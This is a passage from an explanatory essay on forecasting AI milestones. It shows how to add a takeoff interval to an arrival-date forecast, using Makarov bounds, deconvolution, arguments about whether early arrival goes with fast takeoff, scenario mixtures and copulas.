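The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov asked what one can say about a sum if one knows the distribution of each part and nothing about how they are related. G.D. Makarov answered the question in the early 1980s, and Ludger Rüschendorf found similar bounds independently. Let F be the cumulative probability of T1, so that F(s) is the chance of arrival by date s, and let G be the same for D. For any date t, the chance that T2 comes by t is

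- at least the highest value of F(s) + G(t − s) − 1 over all dates s, or zero if that is negative;
- at most the lowest value of F(s) + G(t − s) over all dates s, or 1 if that is greater than 1.

Both limits can be derived from any date s. If T1 comes by s and D lasts no longer than t − s, then T2 comes by t. Two events with probabilities p and q both happen with probability at least p + q − 1, because the chance that at least one happens, which is p + q minus the chance of both, cannot exceed 1. This gives the lower limit. T2 can come by t only if T1 comes by s or D lasts no longer than t − s, since the total is too long if both fail. The chance that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their chances, which gives the upper limit. Every choice of s gives valid limits, so the tightest are the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit across all s.

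For the two scenarios and t = 2030, the upper limit is 50%, which comes from setting s in the middle of 2029. T1 has a 50% chance of coming by then, and D is never as short as half a year. No choice of s gives a lower limit above zero. For t = 2036, the lower limit comes from s = 2028. Arrival by 2028 has a 50% chance and an interval of at most 8 years is certain, so the chance is at least 50 + 100 − 100 = 50%. The upper limit, from s in the middle of 2035, is also 50%. Because the two limits are equal, no assumption about dependence could change the probability for 2036, which is why it was the same in every row of the table. The zero and 40% calculated earlier from Halstead's forecast, for ASI before January 2029, are limits of the same kind, so no other form of dependence could take the chance outside that range.

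Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer, in *Best-possible Bounds for the Distribution of a Sum a Problem of Kolmogorov*, gave a shorter proof and showed that the limits cannot be improved at any date. In *Probabilistic arithmetic. I*, Downs and Williamson (1990) gave numerical methods for computing the limits. Later papers disagreed about whether some relation between the quantities reaches the limits or only comes arbitrarily close. Zhang and Richardson (2024) settled this in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*. Some relation always reaches the upper limit on the chance that T2 comes by a given date. Some relation also reaches the lower limit if at least one quantity is discrete, as in the scenario example. If both are continuous, it may only be possible to come arbitrarily close to the lower limit.

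Frank and colleagues also worked out the limits for several standard distributions. For two exponential waits averaging 5 years each, their formulas give the first and last rows here:

| Chance that T2 arrives within | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0% | 0% | 26% | 73% |
| T1 and D independent | 6% | 26% | 59% | 91% |
| Perfect positive dependence | 18% | 39% | 63% | 86% |
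| Highest possible | 33% | 63% | 86% | 98% |

For someone worried about an early ASI, the worst case is a 63% chance within five years, compared with 39% under perfect positive dependence. To reach 63%, the 63% of cases in which T1 comes within five years have to be the same cases in which D is shorter than five years. Within that group, the earliest arrivals have to go with the longest intervals, so that every total is five years or less. It is hard to think of a reason why AI development should work like this, so a forecaster can reasonably give the outermost part of the range little weight. But the gap between 39% and 63% shows a flaw in the popular test of varying the correlation from −1 to +1 in a simulation. Ferson and colleagues warn that this test gives too narrow a range, because the software tries only one kind of relation for each correlation value.

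Reaching the limits at different dates usually requires different relations between the milestone date and the interval, so the last row of the table is not a possible forecast. In the scenario example, the perfect link that maximises the chance of T2 by 2030 also minimises the chance of T2 by 2040.

Assuming that the dependence is positive can tighten the limits. The usual definition, positive quadrant dependence, requires that for any pair of thresholds, T1 and D both fall below them at least as often as they would under independence. Ferson and colleagues give the formula. In the two-scenario example, the assumption raises the minimum chance of the later milestone by 2030 from zero to 25%, which is the independent figure, and leaves the maximum at 50%. For the exponential waits, it raises the minimum chance of arrival within five years only from zero to about 15%, and the maximum stays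 at 63%. The new minimum is below the independent figure of 26% because, even under positive dependence, many totals that would have been slightly under five years can end up slightly over. A correlation as high as 0.999 doesn't guarantee positive quadrant dependence.

Ferson and colleagues recommend starting from these limits and narrowing them as evidence allows, whereas most analysts start from independence and look for reasons to depart from it. For AI milestones, limits of 0% and 63% are too wide to plan with, but they are a quick way to check whether the dependence needs attention. Williamson, in *Probabilistic Arithmetic*, proposes using such limits to check how robust an assumption of independence is. In the two-scenario example, a ministry that would act by 2030 only if the chance were above 60% doesn't need to consider the dependence, since no relation between T1 and D gives more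 than 50%. It would need to if its threshold were 30%.

If a forecaster gives only a range for D, without saying how likely its parts are, it makes no difference whether D is assumed to be independent of the arrival date. For example, if the first milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2036 and D is "somewhere between 1 and 8 years", the chance of the later milestone by 2030 is between zero and 50% either way, because the range alone allows every early arrival to have the shortest interval or the longest.

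### Converting backwards

Sometimes the published forecast is for the later milestone, T2, and the reader needs the earlier one, T1. Since T2 = T1 + D, drawing T2 and D independently from their distributions and subtracting gives the right average for T1 but the wrong spread. Suppose again that T1 and D are independent, with standard deviations of 5 and 2 years. T2 then has a variance of 25 + 4 = 29 and a standard deviation of 5.4 years. Subtracting independent draws gives a variance of 29 + 4 = 33, and so a standard deviation of 5.7 years for T1 instead of the correct 5.

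The mistake is to treat T2 and D as independent when D is part of T2. A long interval makes the later date later, so the covariance of T2 and D equals the variance of D, 4 square years. The correct calculation is

Var(T1) = Var(T2) + Var(D) − 2 Cov(T2, D) = 29 + 4 − 8 = 25.

According to Williamson, combining distributions step by step fails when the same uncertain quantity appears more than once in an expression. Here D appears twice, once as its own term and once inside T2. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, suggests checking any backward conversion by putting the answer back into the original equation. Adding an independent D to the wrong T1 gives T2 a standard deviation of 6.1 years, compared with 5.4 in the published forecast. Each time T2 is converted to T1 and back in this way, the forecast widens without any new information.

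In the example that introduced convolution, T1 could fall only in 2028, 2029 or 2030. Subtracting D from T2 as if they were independent gives arrival dates from 2026 to 2032, with 14% of the probability before 2028 and 11% after 2030. About a quarter of the probability is therefore on dates that had zero probability in the original forecast.

The right method is deconvolution, which undoes the convolution. Ferson, Kreinovich and Tucker describe it for measurements, where it recovers the distribution of a true value from that of readings that include an independent error. In the example it takes three steps:

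1. T2 has a 15% chance of falling in 2029, which requires arrival in 2028 and a one-year interval. A one-year interval has a probability of 50%, so arrival in 2028 has a chance of 30%.
2. Of the 34% for 2030, arrival in 2028 with a two-year interval accounts for 30% × 30% = 9%. The other 25% comes from arrival in 2029 with a one-year interval, so arrival in 2029 has a chance of 50%.
3. Of the 31% for 2031, the two earlier arrival years account for 6% and 15%. The remaining 10% gives arrival in 2030 a chance of 20%.

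These are the original probabilities. The procedure is sensitive to errors in the published figures because each step divides by 50%, which doubles any error, and the error carries over into the next step.

Ferson gives a shortcut for normal distributions. The forecaster can still simulate the subtraction if T2 and D are drawn with a correlation of sd(D)/sd(T2), here 2/5.4 = 0.37, which brings the standard deviation back to 5 years. The shortcut is only approximate for other shapes. *Avoiding subtraction and division of stochastic signals using normalizing flows* (Pessoa, Schweiger and colleagues, 2025) offers software for the general problem. It uses normalizing flows, a type of neural network that learns the shape of a distribution.

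The shortcut and the three steps both assume that T1 and D are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, T2 has a standard deviation of 6.2 years, and the forecaster has to draw T2 and D with a correlation of 0.72 to recover T1's standard deviation of 5 years. Deconvolving that T2 as if T1 and D were independent gives √(39 − 4) = 5.9 years instead of 5.

A backward conversion that assumes independence sometimes has no solution. If a forecaster gives T2 a standard deviation of 1.5 years and D one of 2 years, the variance of T1 would have to be 2.25 − 4 = −1.75, which is impossible. Either the forecaster believes that a later T1 tends to be followed by a shorter D, or the two estimates are inconsistent.

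## Whether early arrival goes with a short interval

Nobody can measure the correlation between T1 and D, because AI will reach each milestone only once. A forecaster has to choose a value for it by asking what could affect both the arrival date and the interval. Forecasters who have considered the question disagree even about whether it is positive or negative.

### A shared speed

Suppose the earlier milestone is 4 units of progress away and the later one is 2 units beyond it. AI progresses at a constant speed, which is equally likely to be 1 unit or half a unit a year. At the higher speed, the earlier milestone arrives in 4 years, the interval lasts 2 years and the later milestone arrives in 6 years. At the lower speed, the figures are 8, 4 and 12 years. Neither the earlier milestone's arrival time, T1, nor the interval, D, affects the other, but they have a correlation of 1 because the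 same unknown speed determines both.

A forecaster could have the correct distributions for T1 and D and still get T2 wrong by drawing from them separately. Separate draws give T2 a 25% chance of coming in 8 years and a 25% chance of coming in 10, though neither outcome is possible. They also give T2 a standard deviation of 2.2 years instead of 3.

The correlation is weaker if the distances are uncertain too. If the first distance is 2 or 6 units and the second is 1 or 3, independently and with equal probabilities, the averages are still 4 and 2 units, but the correlation between T1 and D falls from 1 to 0.29. This is because most of the uncertainty now comes from the distances, and T1 and D depend on different ones.

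The shared cause also has to last into the interval to link T1 and D. A chip shortage that ends before the earlier milestone delays both dates by the same amount and leaves the interval unchanged, while one that continues through the interval increases both T1 and D.

Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project disagree about how far news should move the later date, and a shared speed affects the answer. In the original example, suppose new evidence raises the chance of the higher speed from 50% to 80%. The average of T1 falls by 1.2 years, from 6 to 4.8, and the average of T2 falls by 1.8 years, from 9 to 7.2. If the evidence had instead shown that the first distance was shorter than expected, both dates would have moved by the same amount. Tadepalli in effect reads METR's findings as news about the distance to the SAR, or about a speed that won't carry over to the next step.

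### Why easier AI would mean a faster takeoff

The distances may also have a common cause. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He defines takeoff as the interval from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks. The main uncertain input is how much computing power it would take, using 2020 algorithms, to train AGI (artificial general intelligence), his term for AI capable of every task. His median estimate was 10³⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations). He also gave the probabilities he would hold if his median were 10³¹, a hundred thousand times lower.

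| Chance that takeoff lasts less than | Median requirement 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 25% | about 40% |
| 3 years | about 50% | about 70% |
| 10 years | about 80% | about 90% |

Davidson called these probabilities "not robust". The first column assumes that AGI arrives by 2100. Each column averages over a wide range of possible requirements, so the probabilities for two specific requirements this far apart would likely differ by more than the table shows.

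The pattern comes from the gap in difficulty between automating 20% and 100% of tasks, which Davidson considers probably the biggest influence on takeoff speed. His best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. In 2023 he doubted that AI could readily automate even 1% of tasks, so both milestones still lay ahead, and the gap between them couldn't be larger than the distance from the AI of that time to full automation. The gap must therefore be small if full automation is fairly easy, but it could be small or large if full automation is very hard. Davidson found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years out of his model unless AGI needed at least 10³⁸ FLOP.

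Late arrival could also lengthen the interval because the inputs to AI research grow more slowly later on. Companies have increased training runs partly by using a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue for ever, and hardware may be near the limits of current designs by the time a late milestone arrives. Davidson notes that both problems are more likely to apply if the 20% milestone is hard to reach. The example shows the effect if AI instead develops at 1 unit a year for six years and at half a unit a year after that. The second distance is always 2 units. If the first distance is 4 units, the earlier milestone arrives in 4 years and the interval lasts 2. If it is 8 units, the milestone arrives in 10 years and the interval lasts 4, because all of it falls in the slow period.

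Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027, 2035 and 2045. It predicts that the later the date, the slower progress will be afterwards, for two reasons. The first is the shared difficulty already described. If each increment of intelligence takes more effort, both the arrival and the takeoff take longer. The second concerns feedback loops, in which AI helps to improve AI by writing better software, designing better chips or building more chip factories. Better software takes effect fastest and new factories slowest, and companies will probably automate the fast loops first. If software improvements alone are enough for an intelligence explosion, it can start early and go quickly, but otherwise it has to wait for chips and factories, and goes slowly.

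The argument from feedback loops is less convincing when T1 is the AC and D runs from the AC to ASI. A weak software loop would lengthen D, but an AC could still arrive early, since it only has to be good at programming. The loop creates a correlation between T1 and D only if AI's help with research also significantly affects when the AC arrives.

Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* reaches the same conclusion in a footnote. The main text compares a fast and a slow takeoff that both start from fully automated science in 2028. In the fast one, software alone produces vastly superhuman AI within months. In the slow one, the feedback loop requires physically automating everything that goes into making AI, including the factories. The footnote calls the shared 2028 start a simplification, because someone who expects a slower takeoff should probably also expect the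 first milestone later.

Forethought and Planned Obsolescence give no figure for the correlation, and their reasoning overlaps heavily with Davidson's. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had investigated the question separately.

### Why a late start could mean a short interval

In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo said he wasn't sure that his own group's model was right to associate early arrival with fast takeoff. Part of him thought that a late takeoff should be extremely fast. By then the world would have built up vast amounts of computing power, and the first methods to reach the threshold would be inefficient, since they would have needed so much of it. A company with an AC that ran on a huge number of chips could set it to work on efficiency, and every improvement would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers.

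In the example where a constant speed of either 1 or half a unit determines everything, the interval is 4 years in the slow world and 2 years in the fast one. Built-up computing power would have to more than double the slow world's speed during the interval to reverse the correlation. If it tripled that speed, the interval after a late arrival would be 1 year and 4 months, and the correlation would be −1.

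Davidson had considered the same build-up and drew a different conclusion. If companies couldn't train AGI by about 2035, he expected there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI available. Companies could use those chips to get better results from systems that fell short of AGI, for instance by letting each one reason for longer or by picking the best of many attempts. He thought this alone could bring AGI forward by about five years if AGI needed 10³⁶ FLOP, and by more if it needed more. On his account, companies would use the chips to reach the milestone sooner, which removes some of the very late arrivals that Kokotajlo's argument is about.

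Kokotajlo's build-up is compatible with the slower growth in inputs that Davidson expects, because a late takeoff can start with a large stock of chips that is growing slowly. Whether the size of the stock or its slow growth matters more depends on what limits progress during takeoff. The large stock shortens the interval if AI researchers can do most of the work on existing chips, while slow growth lengthens it if they need ever larger training runs.

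Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave another argument for negative correlation in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that shorter timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination" and more likely to bring a slow takeoff, because of a smaller compute overhang. A compute overhang is existing computing power that AI developers haven't yet put to use, so capabilities can jump once they do. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, two outsiders try to make the best case for this view, though neither fully accepts it.

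Their case for coordination starts from the industry in 2023, when only a handful of companies, all Western, were at the frontier and most accepted that AI was risky. Training also needed so much computing power that everyone could tell who was doing it. More companies, some of them in China, might catch up later and might be less cautious. An early takeoff would therefore happen while the few companies involved could still agree to go slowly. On overhang, the two writers suggest that new technology or a surge of capital might later cause a jump in the supply of computing power. Regulation could have a similar effect. If governments banned large training runs for five years while chip factories kept working, the ban would delay T1 and leave companies with five years' worth of additional chips when it ended.

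The same two writers point out weaknesses in their case. Companies may become more cautious as they learn more about the risks, and a more intense race could lead them to use up the overhang instead of building it up. A reader objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology and that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. This is some sign of interest in a slowdown at the frontier, but it is far from an agreement between competitors.

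Whether the coordination argument belongs in a forecast depends on the forecast's assumptions. Halstead's August figures, for instance, are conditional on no deliberate slowdown, so a forecaster who adds an interval to them on the same condition should leave out any link between arrival date and interval length that depends on a slowdown. Part of the overhang argument still applies, because the supply of chips can also jump for commercial reasons.

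### The same difficulty by different routes

In Davidson's 2023 work, late arrival goes with a short interval when the difficulty of full automation is held fixed, which seems to contradict his finding about easier AI. Making takeoff two years shorter then delays full automation by three years, so the 20% milestone must come five years later, since T1 = T2 − D.

*For every choice of AGI difficulty* explains why AGI would arrive sooner in a gradual takeoff than in a sudden one. In a gradual takeoff, AI becomes useful well before it can do everything, so it speeds up research, attracts money and frees people to work on AI. In a sudden takeoff, AI isn't much help until just before AGI, so researchers have to make most of the progress without it.

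A version of the unit example reproduces Davidson's figures. In it, full automation is always 15 units away. AI develops at 1 unit a year until the 20% milestone and at 2.5 units a year after it, because AI then helps with the research.

- If the 20% milestone is 5 units away, it arrives in 5 years. The other 10 units take 4 years, so full automation arrives in 9.
- If the 20% milestone is 10 units away, it arrives in 10 years. The other 5 units take 2 years, so full automation arrives in 12.

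In the second case, the 20% milestone comes five years later and full automation three years later, so takeoff is two years shorter. Davidson's simulation is far more detailed than this, but the factor of 2.5 is consistent with it. He found that automating AI research cuts the time from 20% to 100% by about that factor.

Readers of *For every choice of AGI difficulty* objected that its conclusion doesn't follow from fixing the difficulty alone. One pointed out that early usefulness won't bring AGI forward if investment is already so high that more money and people would make no difference. Another showed that the gradual route can reach AGI later if an AI halfway to AGI arrives in the same year on both routes.

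The objection about investment doesn't affect the correlation between T1 and D. If AI gives no help, the speed stays at 1 unit a year, and full automation takes 15 years wherever the 20% milestone lies. If the milestone is 5 units away, the interval is 10 years, and if it is 10 units away, the interval is 5 years. The correlation is still −1, because a longer first stage leaves less of the fixed distance for the second.

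Davidson's two results can both be true because one compares worlds where AI is easy with worlds where it is hard, while the other compares different routes to full automation at a given difficulty. The following example combines them to show the resulting correlation. Full automation is equally likely to be 15 or 45 units away, the 20% milestone is equally likely to lie a third or two thirds of the way there, and the speeds are still 1 and 2.5 units a year.

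| Distance to full automation | Distance to the 20% milestone | T1 (years from now) | D (years) | T2 (years from now) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units | 5 units | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 15 units | 10 units | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 45 units | 15 units | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| 45 units | 30 units | 30 | 6 | 36 |

At each level of difficulty, the correlation between T1 and D is −1. Across all four cases it is +0.29, because the harder worlds have both later arrivals and longer intervals. Statisticians call a reversal of this kind Simpson's paradox. The overall covariance has two parts:

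Cov(T1, D) = average covariance within a difficulty level + covariance between the averages of the levels.

In the table, the first part is −12.5 square years and the second is 22.5, so the covariance is 10. The sign depends on how far apart the levels are. If the harder world is 30 units from full automation instead of 45, the parts become −6.25 and 5.6, and the correlation falls to −0.05.

The right correlation therefore depends on where the uncertainty in T1 comes from. An 80% range of more than forty years for the AC, like Lifland's in August 2026, mostly reflects doubt about how hard the AC is and how fast AI will develop, which suggests a positive correlation. Kokotajlo's range covered only a little over three years. A forecaster that confident has already ruled out most scenarios in which the AC is hard to reach. Much of the remaining uncertainty may be about exactly where the AC lies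 on the path to ASI, which favours a correlation that is near zero or negative.

The sign of the correlation can also change as evidence comes in. If a forecaster learns that full automation is 15 units away, only the first two rows of the table remain possible, and the correlation goes from +0.29 to −1. The forecaster would then expect a longer interval if the 20% milestone arrived in year 5 than if it arrived in year 10. Before learning the distance, the forecaster would have expected a shorter interval after arrival in year 5 than after arrival in year 15.

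### Which date "timelines" refers to

People often say that "short timelines" go with fast takeoff without specifying whether they mean an early T1 or an early T2. The difference matters because T2 includes D, so an early T2 tends to go with a short interval even when T1 and D are independent. If they are independent and have standard deviations of 5 and 2 years, the correlation between D and T2 is 0.37, as in the backward conversion. If they are also normal, the interval is on average 1.4 years shorter than usual when T2 comes ten years before its average.

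A forecaster who used 0.37 as the correlation between T1 and D would raise the standard deviation of T2 from the correct 5.4 years to 6.0. To convert properly, subtract the variance of the interval:

Cov(T1, D) = Cov(T2, D) − Var(D).

The correlation between T1 and D is therefore positive only if the correlation between T2 and D is larger than sd(D)/sd(T2). If T2 and D have standard deviations of 5.4 and 2 years, this threshold is 0.37, and a correlation of 0.2 between T2 and D gives a correlation of −0.17 between T1 and D. A forecaster who heard that "short timelines to ASI go with fast takeoff" and assumed a positive correlation between T1 and D would have the wrong sign in this example.

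Forethought and Planned Obsolescence both refer to the start of takeoff, so their claims are about T1. Davidson's finding about easier AI is about the end of takeoff, since he varied the requirement for full automation, but a rough calculation shows that it also applies to T1. His best guesses are 10³⁶ FLOP for full automation and a 10,000-fold gap, so the 20% milestone needs 10³² FLOP. If full automation needs only 10³¹ FLOP, the 20% milestone needs at most that much, even with no gap. That is at least ten times less computing power than before, so the milestone would arrive earlier.

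A similar mistake can arise from comparing forecasters. According to Planned Obsolescence, people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to mean a milder version of it, which exaggerates how long they think takeoff will last. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will match a typical office worker in 2027, match the best experts in 2031 and become superintelligent in 2033. If one applies the term "AGI" to the 2027 system and the other to the 2031 system, the first will report an interval of six years between AGI and superintelligence, and the second an interval of two. A survey of the two would show a perfect negative correlation between AGI's arrival date and the length of the interval, even though they disagree only about what "AGI" means.

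### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

If AI already speeds up AI research, the feedback loop begins before the first milestone, and its strength affects both T1 and D. The AI Futures Project inferred a speed-up of 1.7 for Anthropic, which is close to the higher of Davidson's two 2023 guesses (1.3 and 1.8) for research at the 20% milestone. Reports from other companies are less clear.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If agents instantly did 46% of all research work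 and people did the rest at their current pace, research would go 1.85 times as fast. The real speed-up could be much smaller, because agents take time, people have to find and repair their failures, and many experiments have to wait for computing power however quickly someone writes the code. Some researchers' agents cost up to $23,000 a day, but spending on agents measures how much companies use them, not how much faster AI improves.

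Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Seven weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The two statements can both be true, since AI can contribute a great deal to each new model without raising the overall rate of progress. The report deserves more weight than an interview remark in estimating the feedback loop because it assessed that rate directly.

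Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. The research group Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability had clearly accelerated, which seemed to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before answering. Since September 2024, the frontier on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The rise has been linear, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should eventually make it steeper.

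A new training method can still speed up progress both before and after the AC if it keeps working throughout the interval. It might not: Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Programming is fairly easy to check, but the work between an AC and ASI includes research judgement and expertise in many other fields, where checking takes longer. Reasoning models could therefore bring the AC forward without shortening the interval after it much.

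Davidson thought the gap between partial and full automation might be large because AI could be much better at some tasks than at others, particularly tasks that are short, easy to check or rich in training data. OpenAI's success rates of 79% and 25% are consistent with this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends suggest. For the length of task that AI completes with 80% success, extrapolating from METR's benchmark gave an estimate 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If AI became useful for research early but still has far to go, development looks more like the gradual route, with an early first milestone and a long interval. This matches the negative correlation Davidson found between the two at a given difficulty.

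These figures can't determine whether the correlation between T1 and D is positive or negative, because they all come from one history, and the correlation describes how T1 and D vary together across all the histories a forecaster still considers possible. The figures can show that a mechanism exists or how strong it is now, but a speed-up measured before the AC isn't enough to determine how large it will be afterwards.

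Even a powerful feedback loop may produce only a small correlation. Suppose the earlier milestone is 4 units of research away, the later one is 2 units beyond it, and research without AI's help proceeds at 1 unit a year. With equal probability, AI either has no effect or makes research 20% faster before the first milestone and three times as fast after it. With AI's help, the interval falls from 2 years to 8 months, but T1 falls only from 4 years to 3.3. If T1 also has a standard deviation of 3 years from unrelated causes, the correlation between T1 and D is only 0.11. The arrival date is therefore weak evidence of the loop's strength, even though that strength matters a great deal for D. Direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research would be a much better guide to the interval than whether the AC came early.

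Measurements also change the correlation a forecaster should use. Once the forecaster knows how fast AI is developing and how long that speed will last, uncertainty about speed no longer correlates T1 and D. Both estimates should already reflect the measured speed, and the correlation should cover only the shared causes that remain unknown. A forecaster who shortens D because of METR's findings and then adds a strong positive correlation for the same reason counts the evidence twice.

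## Building dependence into the calculation

Before linking T1 and D, a forecaster has to know exactly what each estimate describes.

### Making the two estimates fit

Every estimate of D depends on conditions that people rarely write down. Someone who says "about two years from the AC to ASI" may be picturing an AC that arrives in 2028 and runs on the chips companies will own by then, with no government trying to slow development. That is a conditional interval, meaning the distribution of D given a particular arrival date or set of circumstances. It may be a poor estimate for an AC that arrives in 2040, and using it for every arrival date amounts to assuming that D is independent of the arrival date. The forecaster should therefore note which arrival dates the estimate covers, how much computing power it assumes, and whether it allows for a deliberate slowdown.

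The two estimates can assume different conditions without contradicting each other. Halstead's August figures assume no deliberate slowdown. If a forecaster adds an interval that includes a 25% chance of one, the result is a forecast for a world in which governments don't slow AI down before the AC arrives but may do so afterwards. Some readers will want that forecast, but they need to know what it assumes.

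The interval also has to start at the milestone where the first forecast ends. The AC is somewhat weaker than the SC, so adding an SC-to-ASI interval to an AC forecast gives a T2 that is too early by the average time between the AC and the SC. Adding Davidson's interval from 20% automation makes T2 too late, because that interval starts well before the AC and so counts some years twice. Even when both estimates use the same name for the milestone, one may date it from when a system first works inside a company and the other from the system's public release.

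### Milestones that may never arrive

Suppose the earlier milestone has a 90% chance of ever arriving, and the step from there to the later one has an 80% chance of ever being completed. If the two are independent, the later milestone has a 72% chance of ever arriving, and its cumulative probability can never exceed that limit. If they are dependent, the limit can be anywhere from 70%, when the two failures never coincide, to 80%, when they coincide as often as possible. A permanent worldwide ban would block both steps, so a forecaster who mainly worries about a ban should choose a figure near 80%.

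The range applies only if the 80% is a general judgement, such as the chance that anyone could ever build ASI. Most people who estimate the second step assume the first milestone has already arrived. In that case the ceiling is exactly 72%, because the 80% already reflects what the first milestone's arrival implies about the second step.

The ceiling also changes the median. For two independent exponential waits averaging 5 years each, the median for T2 was 8.4 years. With a ceiling of 72%, 8.4 years is the median only among cases where T2 arrives, and the overall chance of arrival by then is 36%. The overall chance reaches 50% at 12.1 years. Forecasters who give only one of these dates should state which one it is.

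### Separate intervals for each arrival period

The most direct way to link T1 and D is to divide the possible arrival dates into a few periods and estimate D for each. In this example, the forecaster has estimated the chance of an interval under two years:

| Arrival period | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of a short interval after such an arrival | Chance of both | Chance of both if independent |
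|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 60% | 18% | 12% |
| Middle | 40% | 40% | 16% | 16% |
| Late | 30% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Total | 100% | – | 40% | 40% |

The overall chance of a short interval is 40% with or without dependence, but early arrival followed by a short interval is 50% more likely than it would be under independence. To simulate T2, the forecaster draws an arrival date, finds the period it falls in, draws D from that period's distribution and adds D to the arrival date.

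This method can represent any relation between T1 and D, including ones that a correlation misses, such as intervals that are shortest when T1 falls in the middle of its range. It also suits people who think in terms of causes. Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, mostly argue for a different method, but they find conditional estimates more suitable when an analyst relies on an expert's understanding of how a system works.

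The disadvantages are that the forecaster has to make many judgements and keep them consistent. Five periods with three percentiles each require fifteen estimates of D. The estimates also have to average out to the forecaster's overall view. Someone who had put the overall chance of a short interval at 50% would have to revise either that figure or the table if the table implied a different chance.

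The method treats T1 and D as independent within each period, so it misses a modest part of their dependence. If T1 is normal and the average D rises linearly with T1, three periods with 30%, 40% and 30% of the probability capture 81% of the covariance, and five equally likely periods capture 90%.

### A mixture of scenarios

A forecaster who can say why T1 and D might be related can build the calculation around the reasons. This means describing a few ways AI development could go, giving each a probability, and estimating T1 and D within each. The figures here are invented:

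| Scenario | Probability | T1: average (standard deviation) | D: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software is enough | 30% | 3 years (2) | 1 year (1) |
| Progress also needs many more chips | 50% | 7 years (3) | 3 years (2) |
| Progress needs new ideas | 20% | 15 years (6) | 6 years (5) |

Each run of the simulation picks a scenario according to its probability, then draws T1 and D from that scenario. Even if T1 and D are independent within every scenario, their overall correlation is 0.41, because the scenarios with later arrivals also have longer intervals. The standard deviation of T2 is 7.4 years, but it would be 6.4 years if the forecaster drew T1 and D separately from their overall distributions.

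*Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews how analysts get judgements about dependence from experts. It describes the general idea as adding explanatory variables whose uncertainty is easier to judge. In its example, the costs of a project's activities are related because environmental conditions affect several of them.

Scenarios make it easy to include a deliberate slowdown or a second step that never succeeds, and to see how new evidence changes each scenario's probability. Suppose T1 is normally distributed within each scenario and five years pass without the earlier milestone. The probability of the software scenario then falls from 30% to 8%, and that of the new-ideas scenario rises from 20% to 31%. The average interval increases from 3 years to 3.8, even though the forecaster hasn't changed the estimate of D within any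 scenario.

Scenarios can easily exaggerate the correlation if one combines everything slow and another everything fast, because a late first milestone may leave less distance to the second. If T1 and D have a correlation of −0.5 within each scenario in the table, their overall correlation falls from 0.41 to 0.14.

### Rank correlations and copulas

A third option keeps the original distributions for T1 and D and adds only a rule for pairing their percentiles. The rule is called a copula. If F(s) is the chance that T1 comes by date s and G(d) is the chance that the interval lasts no longer than d, the copula C gives the chance of both:

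P(T1 ≤ s and D ≤ d) = C(F(s), G(d)).

Under independence, C multiplies the two chances. Clemen and Reilly cite Sklar's 1959 proof that every joint distribution can be written using a function like C, so a forecaster can always consider the two distributions and the link between them separately.

A rank correlation measures how closely T1 and D move together, using their percentiles instead of their values in years. The most common version, Spearman's, is the ordinary correlation between the percentiles of T1 and D. It doesn't depend on the shapes of the distributions, so it can reach 1 even for the normal T1 and lognormal D whose ordinary correlation could not exceed 0.64.

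The most widely used rule is the normal copula, which pairs percentiles in the same way as two correlated normal quantities. To simulate it with a rank correlation of 0.5:

1. Convert the rank correlation to an ordinary correlation for the underlying normal quantities, r = 2 sin(π × 0.5/6) = 0.518.
2. Draw two independent numbers, z₁ and z₂, from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Replace z₂ with r·z₁ + √(1 − r²)·z₂.
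3. Look up the percentile of each number in the normal distribution.
4. Take T1 and D at those percentiles of their own distributions, and add them.

If T1 comes at its 10th percentile, the median interval under this rule is the 25th percentile of D. The rule can also handle "never", which ranks last. If the earlier 90% and 80% are treated as general judgements, an r of 0.5 gives a ceiling of about 75%.

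Forecasters who already have columns of draws can get nearly the same result by rearranging them, using a method that Iman and Conover published in 1982. They create two reference columns of normal scores with the correlation they want, then put the D column in an order that matches. The smallest value of D goes next to the smallest T1 if the two smallest scores are in the same row of the reference columns, and so on through the ranks. Five draws are enough to show the effect:

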